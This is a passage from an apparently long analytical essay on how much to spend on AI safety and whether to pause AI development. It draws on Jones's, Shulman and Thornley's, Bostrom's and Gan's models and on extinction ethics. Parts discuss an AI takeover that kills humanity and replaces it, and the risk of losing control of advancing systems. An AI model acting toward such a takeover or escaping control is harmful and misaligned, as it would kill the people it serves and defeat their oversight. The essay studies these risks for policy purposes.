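| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending according to Jones | Corrected | Corrected, with modest concern for future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 | 0 |
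| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% | 29.5% |

After the correction, people who care only about those now alive should spend on safety only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. A 5 percent risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would still justify spending more than 8 percent of GDP a year. The sceptical superforecasters' estimate of 0.12 percent would justify no spending. In most of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend would probably be zero.

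Jones presents concern for future generations as strengthening an already strong case. But in the corrected version, at a risk of 1 percent, including that concern raises the recommended spending from nothing to nearly 5 percent of GDP.

### What the first hundred billion would have to achieve

The corrected figures still depend on a curve that nobody has measured. Jones's baseline for effectiveness is roughly the middle of a range that runs from almost useless to almost perfect. It is especially doubtful for the first few billion dollars, because what a field could do with a whole year's GDP may be a poor guide to what it could do with that much smaller sum.

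Jones's slides describe a smaller budget of $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, as "straightforward to justify". That is about $300 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

On Jones's baseline curve, the first $100 billion would achieve only a little over a third of the target. But the target is low enough that someone could reasonably expect safety research to reach it, especially if the research has had little money so far. The calculation also leaves out people outside the United States, who make up about 96 percent of those an extinction would kill.

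### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use published estimates, mainly by the philosopher Toby Ord, to calculate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

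Their package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's chance of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
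3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package easily passes a cost-benefit test, even with an unfavourable discount rate and value of life. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

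The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, like Jones's effectiveness figures. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which is probably right for the package as a whole.

However, Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, out of itemised costs of about $320 billion. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, so the package could pass the test even if the AI part were useless. The AI spending can also be justified by itself. By the same calculation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Someone who rejects this spending has to believe either that the danger is minute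 or that safety research is almost worthless.

### Why they don't appeal to future generations

Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for a book on longtermism, and they want longtermists to use this argument in politics instead of their usual one, which is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They argue that governments acting on the usual argument would have to place extreme burdens on living people in exchange for tiny reductions in existential risk. Governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. They would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this.

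A democratic government that tried this would lose most of its voters. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so the policies it supports seldom take much more from them than they would choose to give. American agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

Future generations can still count to the extent that living people care about them. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges for survivors. Jones's "modest" concern for future people implies far more spending. At a risk of 1 percent, counting one future generation adds 4.9 percent of GDP in the corrected model, or about $4,000 a year for each American. Few politicians would want to propose that, so the worry about democratic acceptance also applies to the larger versions of Jones's case.

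Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because each safety measure removes less risk once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 percent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and an early-warning system might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point more.

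This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it is less reassuring about AI. If the affordable measures all work moderately well, little risk remains and the two policies end up similar. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, those measures may leave most of the danger in place. The main option left would then be a long delay, and the two policies could diverge. A longtermist might accept a 50-year delay to remove a few percentage points of risk, while a cost-benefit analysis based on the lives of present people would probably count against it.

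### What safety receives now

Current spending is far below any of these amounts. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates a worldwide total of $0.7 billion to $1.25 billion for 2025, including $400 million to $700 million from AI companies and $100 million to $200 million from governments. The estimate comes from secondary sources and is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Charitable funding has risen quickly since then. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* of July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than doubling its donations in 2026, and two smaller funders, Macroscopic and Longview, are at least tripling theirs. Macroscopic plans to give about $100 million. Even with this growth, the worldwide total for the year is probably in the low billions at most.

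| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| About $1 billion a year | Worldwide spending on AI safety in 2025 |
| Up to $1 billion a year | AI's part of Shulman and Thornley's package |
| $100 billion | The budget Jones calls straightforward to justify |
| Over $310 billion a year | 1 percent of American GDP, Jones's usual minimum |
| Up to $567 billion | Anthropic's planned spending on computing power |

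The last figure comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It is one company's planned spending on computing power, not a yearly budget, but it is several hundred times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2025. For another comparison, Lashkari points out that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, a danger with more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes than AI. That is close to Jones's minimum, so there would be a precedent for spending 1 percent of GDP on a global threat, but not for spending 8 percent.

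Staff numbers are just as lopsided. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) compares the investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though companies define safety work differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

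Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That view is still reasonable after the correction, but it now depends on the risk being several percent or on the next few billion dollars being much more productive than Jones's curve implies. Shulman and Thornley's test supports it better, because the spending has to achieve very little to pass.

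### Whether research could absorb the money

The AI safety field is too small to use $100 billion quickly. The EA Crux Project estimates that between 2,000 and 3,500 people worldwide work on AI safety full-time, and it regards this as the main constraint on spending. Another of its pages, *Safety Research & Resources*, counts only about 1,100 researchers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Even with 3,500 people, $100 billion would be about $29 million per person. If the field grew by 25 percent a year, it would be about nine times as large after a decade, which is still too small to spend $100 billion on salaries.

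Computing power could absorb much more money. Safety researchers could run experiments on the largest models instead of small ones, and they could use AI systems to do part of the work. Anthropic's plans show that it is possible to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips. But researchers would still need good ideas about what to test, and MIRI worries that any AI system capable of solving the alignment problem may itself be dangerous. A budget that grows over several years, as people train and projects produce results, makes more sense than spending a fixed share of GDP from the first year.

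A large budget would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects and easier to sell, so a company could count a lot of product development as safety spending. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risks also affect how AI develops, whereas Jones treats safety spending as a separate choice that doesn't affect development. A regulator would have to decide which work counts, and outsiders would have to check it.

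### Why companies spend too little

A company that lowers the risk of extinction bears the full cost and receives almost none of the benefit. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and its system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is 80 million, of whom 50 work for the company. Its managers may care about the other deaths, and its investors lose everything if the system kills them too, but neither fact gives the company a financial reason to spend as much as preventing those deaths is worth. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities.

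Companies have a commercial incentive to prevent some failures, because they lose business if their models delete customers' files or leak their data. That incentive is weakest when the failure is human extinction, because no customers would be left to switch to a competitor.

Competition makes the problem worse. Jones describes this competition to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A laboratory may expect that if it slows down, its rivals will build the dangerous system anyway, and it may believe that it would be more careful than they are. Anthropic seems to reason this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will adopt its other proposals for pacing only if the whole industry does.

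Differences in how careful companies are also limit what voluntary spending can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If any one of several companies could cause a catastrophe, extra spending by the most careful one removes only part of the danger, unless the others adopt what it learns.

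Lashkari asks whether private decisions about AI safety are inefficient and what exactly the externalities are. Jones believes these decisions are almost certainly inefficient but does not include competing companies in the model. The model can therefore help a society decide how much to spend on safety, but not how to get anyone to spend it. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Companies that use more computing power would contribute more, and the government could fund work whose results every company can use. The tax would also make development somewhat more expensive and therefore slower.

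Governments have a similar incentive to leave the work to others. An American programme that prevents extinction would save people everywhere, but American cost-benefit analyses usually include only the benefits to Americans. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

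### Money and time

Jones asks how much money people should give up for safety, and Bostrom asks how long they should delay AI for it. The two can be compared using the value of a statistical life. If AI would end all ordinary deaths when it arrived, a year's delay would expose people to the usual risk of dying that year, about 0.8 percent. At $10 million a life, that is $80,000 a person, or about $26 trillion for the United States. Spending $100 billion on safety is then equivalent to waiting about a day and a half, or about two weeks if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

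People who want AI soon for its medical benefits have a strong reason to favour a large safety budget. They would lose very little from it compared with even a short pause, and they would gain as much as anyone from a safer launch. Barnett could oppose nearly every proposed delay and still support spending a hundred times as much on safety research.

Spending on safety need not slow development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety either from its customers or from research into more capable AI. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and in a version with a lower starting risk, from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability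 by at most one more percentage point.

Gan, like Jones, has to assume how productive safety research is. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still far too high to accept, so if the danger is close to Gan's baseline, spending on this scale is not enough without other measures.

Some safety work also takes time, however much is spent on it. Researchers may need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and some problems appear only after people have used a system for months. In Bostrom's model, research moves fastest once a capable system exists, so a large budget would be most useful if trained people and spare computing power were ready by then.

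More spending on safety research could shorten a pause or justify one. Under Bostrom's simple rule, if the starting risk is 50 percent, research that lowers the risk by 20 percent a year instead of 8 percent shortens the best wait by nearly two years and more than halves the risk at launch. If the starting risk is 10 percent, neither rate is fast enough to justify waiting, but a rate of 200 percent a year would justify a one-year pause.

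## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive

If only people now alive count, a 10 percent risk of extinction hardly justifies a halt of several decades. Supporters of such a halt have to argue that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. People often conflate concern for the people a catastrophe would kill, concern for the future people who would never live, and concern for humanity itself, which some philosophers think is worth preserving apart from the welfare of its members. The distinction matters for regulation because a delay can do great harm to people now alive, hardly any to future generations, and none to humanity itself.

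### Two worlds

A thought experiment in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) separates the first concern from the other two. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B.

On an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad because all that matters is the suffering and death involved in going extinct. On this view, being extinct harms nobody, because nobody is left to harm. On a further-loss view, the catastrophe in World B is far worse because it also prevents everything that later generations would have enjoyed or achieved. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing all of them is much greater than the difference between peace and killing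 99 percent.

The two views also disagree about an extinction that kills no one. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die peacefully of old age. An equivalence theorist sees nothing wrong with this. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Equivalence views follow from person-affecting theories, but extinction is still a serious matter under them. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that being extinct would be bad, yet they want doctors to do more to prevent extinction because it would probably come about violently. Toby Ord, who also counts the loss of future generations, recommends spending 1 percent of the world's output on reducing existential risk, or about $1 trillion in 2023. Jones usually arrives at the same share of output as a minimum for the United States, without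 counting future generations.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom gave the best-known argument about the further loss in a 2003 essay. It starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also exist as minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

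Bostrom concludes from this argument that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 1 percent of that future, which would justify a delay of over 10 million years, the figure for a future of just one billion years.

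On this reckoning, the main question about a government pause is whether it makes survival more likely, and its length hardly matters. The argument works as well for friendship, knowledge or art as it does for pleasure, provided that more of these things is better and that they count about equally whenever they occur.

In the same essay, Bostrom explains why a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, so preventing it is very important but does not outweigh everything else. If people now alive have some chance of living for an extremely long time, they have much more to lose from extinction, but they could also die of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh these two dangers against each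 other. The timing models of 2026 make this comparison.

Extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths of everyone alive only if the future would be good. The philosopher Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit leaned towards thinking it would be, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. Mogensen cites people's treatment of animals as a reason for doubt, and as a bad sign for any digital minds that people might one day use as tools. A few philosophers think extinction would be an improvement, though most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

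### Asteroids and successors

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning for a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody to settle the stars, but denies that it applies to AI. An AI that had killed everyone would presumably keep running, and it might build its own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would kill eight billion people but not prevent the 10²³ future lives. Regulators would then have to weigh those eight billion deaths against the lives that faster medical progress might save, just as they would on a person-affecting view.

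The objection relies on a real ambiguity. Bostrom's essay defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that can cover an AI built on Earth. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who discuss extinction use "humanity" in many senses, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Two people can agree that humanity must not die out even though one of them would be content for machines to replace it.

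Barnett's objection also covers only one of the two routes to catastrophe, leaving out misuse. Toby Tremlett, replying to the essay online, notes that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon before any AI system can maintain itself. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Extinction through misuse could therefore leave the world as empty as an asteroid strike would.

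In the case of an AI takeover, the usual reply is that the successors might not be conscious. They could build a highly complex civilisation in which nobody feels anything, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that this assumes, without justification, that biological matter has some special quality that computers lack. But people can doubt that AI successors would have good lives without assuming this, because even conscious minds might not be happy. Another critic, Dylan Richardson, suggests that AI minds might have only brief flashes of experience, or might mostly suffer.

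The AIs might also care about none of the things that people value. Barnett thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one. That would be a fair starting point if we knew nothing about the AIs, but in this scenario they have just killed eight billion people, which is strong evidence that they give little weight to the welfare of others.

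David Denkenberger replies that the far future would drop out of the calculation only if a universe run by AI were worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. If it were worth even one part in a billion less, the loss would equal 10¹⁴ lives out of 10²³, which is more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. The replacement argument therefore cannot remove the far future from the calculation, though this reply does not establish whether the AI's universe would be better or worse.

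### Keeping humanity for its own sake

Barnett suspects that many people who want to delay AI are motivated by a preference for their own species rather than by a calculation about future welfare. Barnett compares them to nationalists who care more about the survival of the nation than about the people in it.

Some philosophers defend roughly this kind of preference. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. Johann Frick applies this to humanity, which he thinks is valuable because of its unique capacities for thought, feeling and morality. Frick's view explains why many people want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible to exist. It also answers Barnett, because it implies that we would not have enough reason to let an AI civilisation replace us even if it would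 be somewhat better than ours.

Mogensen raises two doubts about this defence. First, Cohen's principle protects only things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity's record includes so much cruelty that Robert Nozick thought that, after the Holocaust, its end would no longer be "a special tragedy". Second, humans have driven other species to extinction, which is what they fear AI will do to them. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as species did in the great mass extinctions, so someone who wants to conserve valuable things may have as much reason to object to humanity as to protect it.

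The preference need not be about biology. Mogensen describes a definition that counts future people as human if they came about through changes we could endorse, however strange their minds and bodies. Under that definition, descendants who gradually chose to become partly artificial might count as human, but an AI that killed everyone would not. People think about their own families in a similar way. Barnett admits to being partial towards family, friends and other people now alive, and it is hard to see why partiality towards one's grandchildren would be unreasonable just because they are not born yet.

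Barnett also uses a thought experiment to argue that people care much less about their species than they think. In one future, everyone now alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and then a completely new set of humans replaces them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first future, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

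Most people would probably choose the first future, so there is a limit to what they would give up to keep the species going. But the example doesn't show that they would give up nothing. The first future also offers 98 more years of life and utopia instead of hell, which could outweigh even a strong wish for humanity to continue. A fairer test would give everyone the same 100 good years and vary only who came afterwards. The example also leaves out the gamble that AI involves, since the century of utopia is guaranteed. Barnett concedes that the example does not apply directly to AI and that people may have some preference for avoiding extinction.

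Other evidence about what people want is mixed. Barnett cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But hardly any politician would be indifferent to news that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive could still expect a long and happy life.

### Predicting the far future

People who care a great deal about future generations may still doubt that they can help them. Barnett argues that claims about effects billions of years from now are not credible, since experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. No government would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits in a billion years.

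The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events, because extinction is permanent. If humanity dies out in 2040, there will be no people in the year 3000. It is harder to predict how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Barnett argues that people may eventually lose control to AI whatever they do now. In that case, preventing a takeover today would only delay the loss of control, and the delay would be very short by astronomical standards.

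Mogensen compares a similar puzzle to the death of a young woman who steps in front of a bus. If she had not died that day, she might have died of the same injuries a few weeks later, but hardly anyone would say the accident deprived her of only a few weeks of life. We compare her death with the life she would have had if the bus had missed her. The analogy helps answer the claim that a prevented extinction would soon have happened anyway for the same reason. It is a weaker reply to Barnett, who thinks the loss of control is more like old age, which would have come eventually even without the accident.

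By Bostrom's arithmetic, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, but this figure depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average, the same reduction is worth 1 percent of that, or a delay of 10 years. Denkenberger replies that permanent loss of control may be likely but is not certain. If humanity has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years, its expected future is a million years, and one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years.

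The further-loss argument therefore holds despite much doubt about the future, but only for people willing to act on small chances of enormous gains. Standard decision theory gives them some reason to hesitate. Mogensen explains that when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the theory require a limit on how much any outcome can count. Otherwise, a person could prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. Given such a limit, 10²³ future lives need not matter 10 trillion times as much as 10 billion.

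Barnett's doubt also applies to both sides of the argument. Charlie Guthmann objects that nobody can treat the harms of AI as unpredictable and then take its benefits for granted. Barnett would presumably answer that the benefits come sooner. That is true of medicine, but a catastrophe that kills everyone within a few decades would also come soon. Unpredictability is a reason to give less weight to the distant future, but not to the deaths of people now alive.

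### Children born during a halt

A halt of several decades also makes it unclear who counts as a present person on a person-affecting view. Halting AI would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people born 30 years from now might not exist if governments chose differently. A strict version of the view gives them no weight in today's decision. But once they are born, a failed launch would kill them along with everyone else, and hardly anyone would say that a regulator in 2066 could ignore everybody under 40.

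Counting people not yet born makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, that a 40-year halt would lower the risk to 1 percent, and that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths. During the halt, four billion of the eight billion people now alive would die, and four billion others would be born. The table counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death.

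| Who counts | Average loss from launching today | Average loss from halting for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.8 billion lives | 4.04 billion lives |
| People alive today and those born in the next 40 years | 1.2 billion | 4.08 billion |
| People alive today and the next 36 billion to be born | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion |

The halt breaks even only when the calculation includes about 36 billion future people, which is 360 years of births at 100 million a year. A long halt is therefore harder to defend for the sake of today's children and their children alone. Its supporters need only care about the next few centuries as much as the present and believe that the halt would lower the risk as much as the calculation assumes. They don't need to assume that people will fill other galaxies.

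### When the ethics changes the policy

Bostrom's simple rule for when to launch can be adapted for someone who cares only about avoiding an existential catastrophe. The yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity or its prospects replaces the yearly chance of dying from other causes. Bostrom describes Binder's 2021 model of the same trade-off.

The next table assumes a starting risk of 10 percent, an ordinary death rate of 0.8 percent a year, and a risk of 0.1 percent a year from other existential dangers. The last figure is invented, and the model assumes that a successful launch would remove those other dangers.

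| Rate at which the risk from AI falls | Best wait if only living people count | Best wait if only existential risk counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | None | 37 years |
| 8% a year | 1.2 years | 26 years |
| 20% a year | 4.8 years | 15 years |
| 200% a year | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

The choice between the two ethical views matters most when safety research is slow. At 2 percent a year, one implies launching at once and the other implies waiting more than a generation. When research is very fast, the recommended launch dates differ by only a year.

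Even an impersonal view favours launching eventually. At a rate of 2 percent a year, it favours launching while the risk is still nearly 5 percent, because by then waiting would add more risk from other dangers than further research would remove. If other existential dangers reached 0.8 percent a year, the two columns in the table would be identical. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom also summarises, suggests that faster growth could make long-run survival more likely by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

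Someone who is unsure which view is right could calculate an option's expected value by weighting each view by the probability that it is correct. But views that count enormous numbers of lives then dominate the result. For a person who gives only a 1 percent chance to the view that 10²³ future lives count fully, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth 10¹⁹ lives, so the interests of the eight billion people now alive hardly affect the decision.

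As Mogensen explains, MacAskill and colleagues propose a different method for theories whose scales cannot be compared directly. They rescale the theories so that each one's influence is proportional to its probability, however large the values it assigns. In a choice between two options, the method selects the one more likely to be better. With more options, it can favour a compromise.

As a simplified example, suppose launching now, a short pause and a long halt have invented scores of 90, 100 and 0 on a person-affecting view, and 0, 60 and 100 on an impersonal view. Someone who is 60 percent confident in the person-affecting view, and weights the scores by confidence, would get totals of 54, 84 and 40 and choose the pause. Choosing the halt would require more than about 71 percent confidence in the impersonal view. Different scores would move that threshold, but a short pause does well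 whenever it scores fairly high on both views.

Mogensen adds that this kind of uncertainty can make the future look somewhat less valuable. For example, some plausible theories treat inequality as bad in itself and others treat it as neutral, but none treats it as good, so anyone who gives some weight to each of them will count future inequality as a loss. This loss lowers the value of survival but need not cancel it.

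Heavy safety spending is the easiest policy to support, whether the priority is people alive now or future generations. A long halt is the hardest to support because people alive now would give up the most, and the case for it depends on what happens to humanity afterwards.

| Main concern | Heavy safety spending | Pause of a year or two | Halt of several decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom a catastrophe would kill | Worthwhile if the risk is several percent, or if early projects achieve a lot | Worthwhile if each year lowers the risk by roughly a percentage point | Worthwhile only if the risk is well above 10 percent or AI would prevent few deaths |
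| Future people who would never live | Worthwhile at much higher levels | Worthwhile if it lowers total existential risk at all | Worthwhile if it lowers total existential risk and eventually ends |
| Humanity itself | Worthwhile, though the view sets no amount | Worthwhile if it makes humanity's survival more likely | Worthwhile even if permanent, provided other dangers do not destroy humanity |

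## How much safety a year of delay buys

The safety case for a delay depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, whether someone's main concern is living people, future generations or humanity itself. The rate at which safety research lowers the risk therefore decides most disputes about a pause. If only living people count, then under Bostrom's timing rule someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should wait as long as research lowers it by more than about 0.8 percent a year. The threshold rises to 7 percent a year at a risk of 10 percent, and to 15 percent a year at a risk of 5 percent.

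Nobody has measured how quickly research lowers the risk of extinction. Engineers usually judge a safety measure by counting accidents before and after they introduce it, but this doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once. Smaller accidents are an imperfect substitute because AI keeps changing. If incidents double in a year when models also become far more capable, safety research may have failed, or it may have prevented a much larger increase.

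### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The model has one laboratory, which at full speed devotes 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to research into more capable AI, and 5 percent to safety research. At that speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, and its computing power doubles every six months.

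Operating a capable AI system carries some risk of losing control every month. Advancing to a stronger system adds a further risk, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. This second risk depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Slower development therefore means more months of operating dangerous systems without making the advances any safer, unless safety research makes good use of the extra time.

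Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of danger:

monthly danger = (danger from operating + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger from the current system and from every later one. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of the laboratory's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. More computing power speeds up the research, but with diminishing returns. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, it would use 20 times as much as usual but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

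The regulator makes two promises. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which Gan sets at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or nearly 5 percent in total. The other is a limit on delay. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, since a rival country might otherwise take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly the laboratory can learn:

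1. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from operating the final system would be 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge has to halve it nearly six times.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The regulator has 30 months: the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
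4. If productivity is only 0.57 of the fitted value, the task takes all 30 months. Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

This test is generous because it allows the laboratory to use all its computing power for safety work throughout the period, which would leave none for building the final system.

### Learn, then replay

Under Gan's plan for keeping both promises, the laboratory stops making its AI more capable for up to a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original full-speed schedule, starting a year late.

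A year's delay is much less of a burden than it sounds because computing power keeps growing. The original schedule would have taken half of the laboratory's computing power. A year later, the laboratory has four times as much, so the same schedule takes only an eighth, and the laboratory reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late. It can use the other seven-eighths for safety research or for customers. If computing power did not grow, the delayed schedule would still take half of it.

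At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 75 percent. The table shows what Gan's plans achieve.

| Safety productivity (fitted value = 1) | Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No plan keeps both promises | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 8% | 13% |
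| 1 | Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | Learn for 7.5 months, then keep 39% of computing power for customers | 8% | 4.1% |

A regulator who is sure that productivity is at least the fitted value can choose the plan with the smallest loss, 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who can rule out only values below 0.69 has to accept a loss of 13 percent. In both cases most of the loss comes early. Although the five-year figure looks modest, customers receive nothing for 30 months under the 12-month plan, which a company or a government would find very hard to accept.

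These losses cover only the value of AI services to customers. They exclude deaths caused by treatments arriving a year late, so they can't be compared directly with Barnett's count of deaths from delay. The ceiling also limits risk less than it may appear to. Companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a total risk of 77 percent. The risk in the table is far lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling until near the end of the period.

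The plan depends heavily on early research still applying to later systems. If half of the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the 12-month plan requires productivity above the fitted value. Methods developed on today's models would have to protect people from much more capable systems, and MIRI's researchers expect them to fail.

### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which gives them "for the sake of example". The paper stresses how uncertain the forecasters are about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, the risk falls from 75 percent to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

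To get the fitted productivity from this example, Gan treats the system of assessors and caps as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The answer is 8.3 percent a month, which compounds to about 64 percent over a year.

So the model cannot measure how much safety a year of delay adds, because a guess about that was one of its inputs. It is still useful for working out what follows from a given guess. For example, if the risk at full speed is 10 percent and a year's pause removes the same share of it, the risk falls to about 4 percent. That drop of about six percentage points is much less than 35, but still several times the 0.85 points at which a year's delay breaks even for people now alive.

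Gan also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The productivity thresholds stayed the same, but this offers limited reassurance because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk. A lower risk would make a fixed ceiling easier to meet.

A slowdown that would otherwise reduce risk can increase it if safety research is unproductive. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits research into more capable AI to 7.7 percent of computing power and assigns 25 percent to safety raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Development takes a year longer, and the laboratory spends that year operating dangerous systems without learning how to control them. Under a strict cap on monthly risk, low productivity instead lengthens the delay. One version of the cap delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half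 that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it.

### Whether to pause early or late

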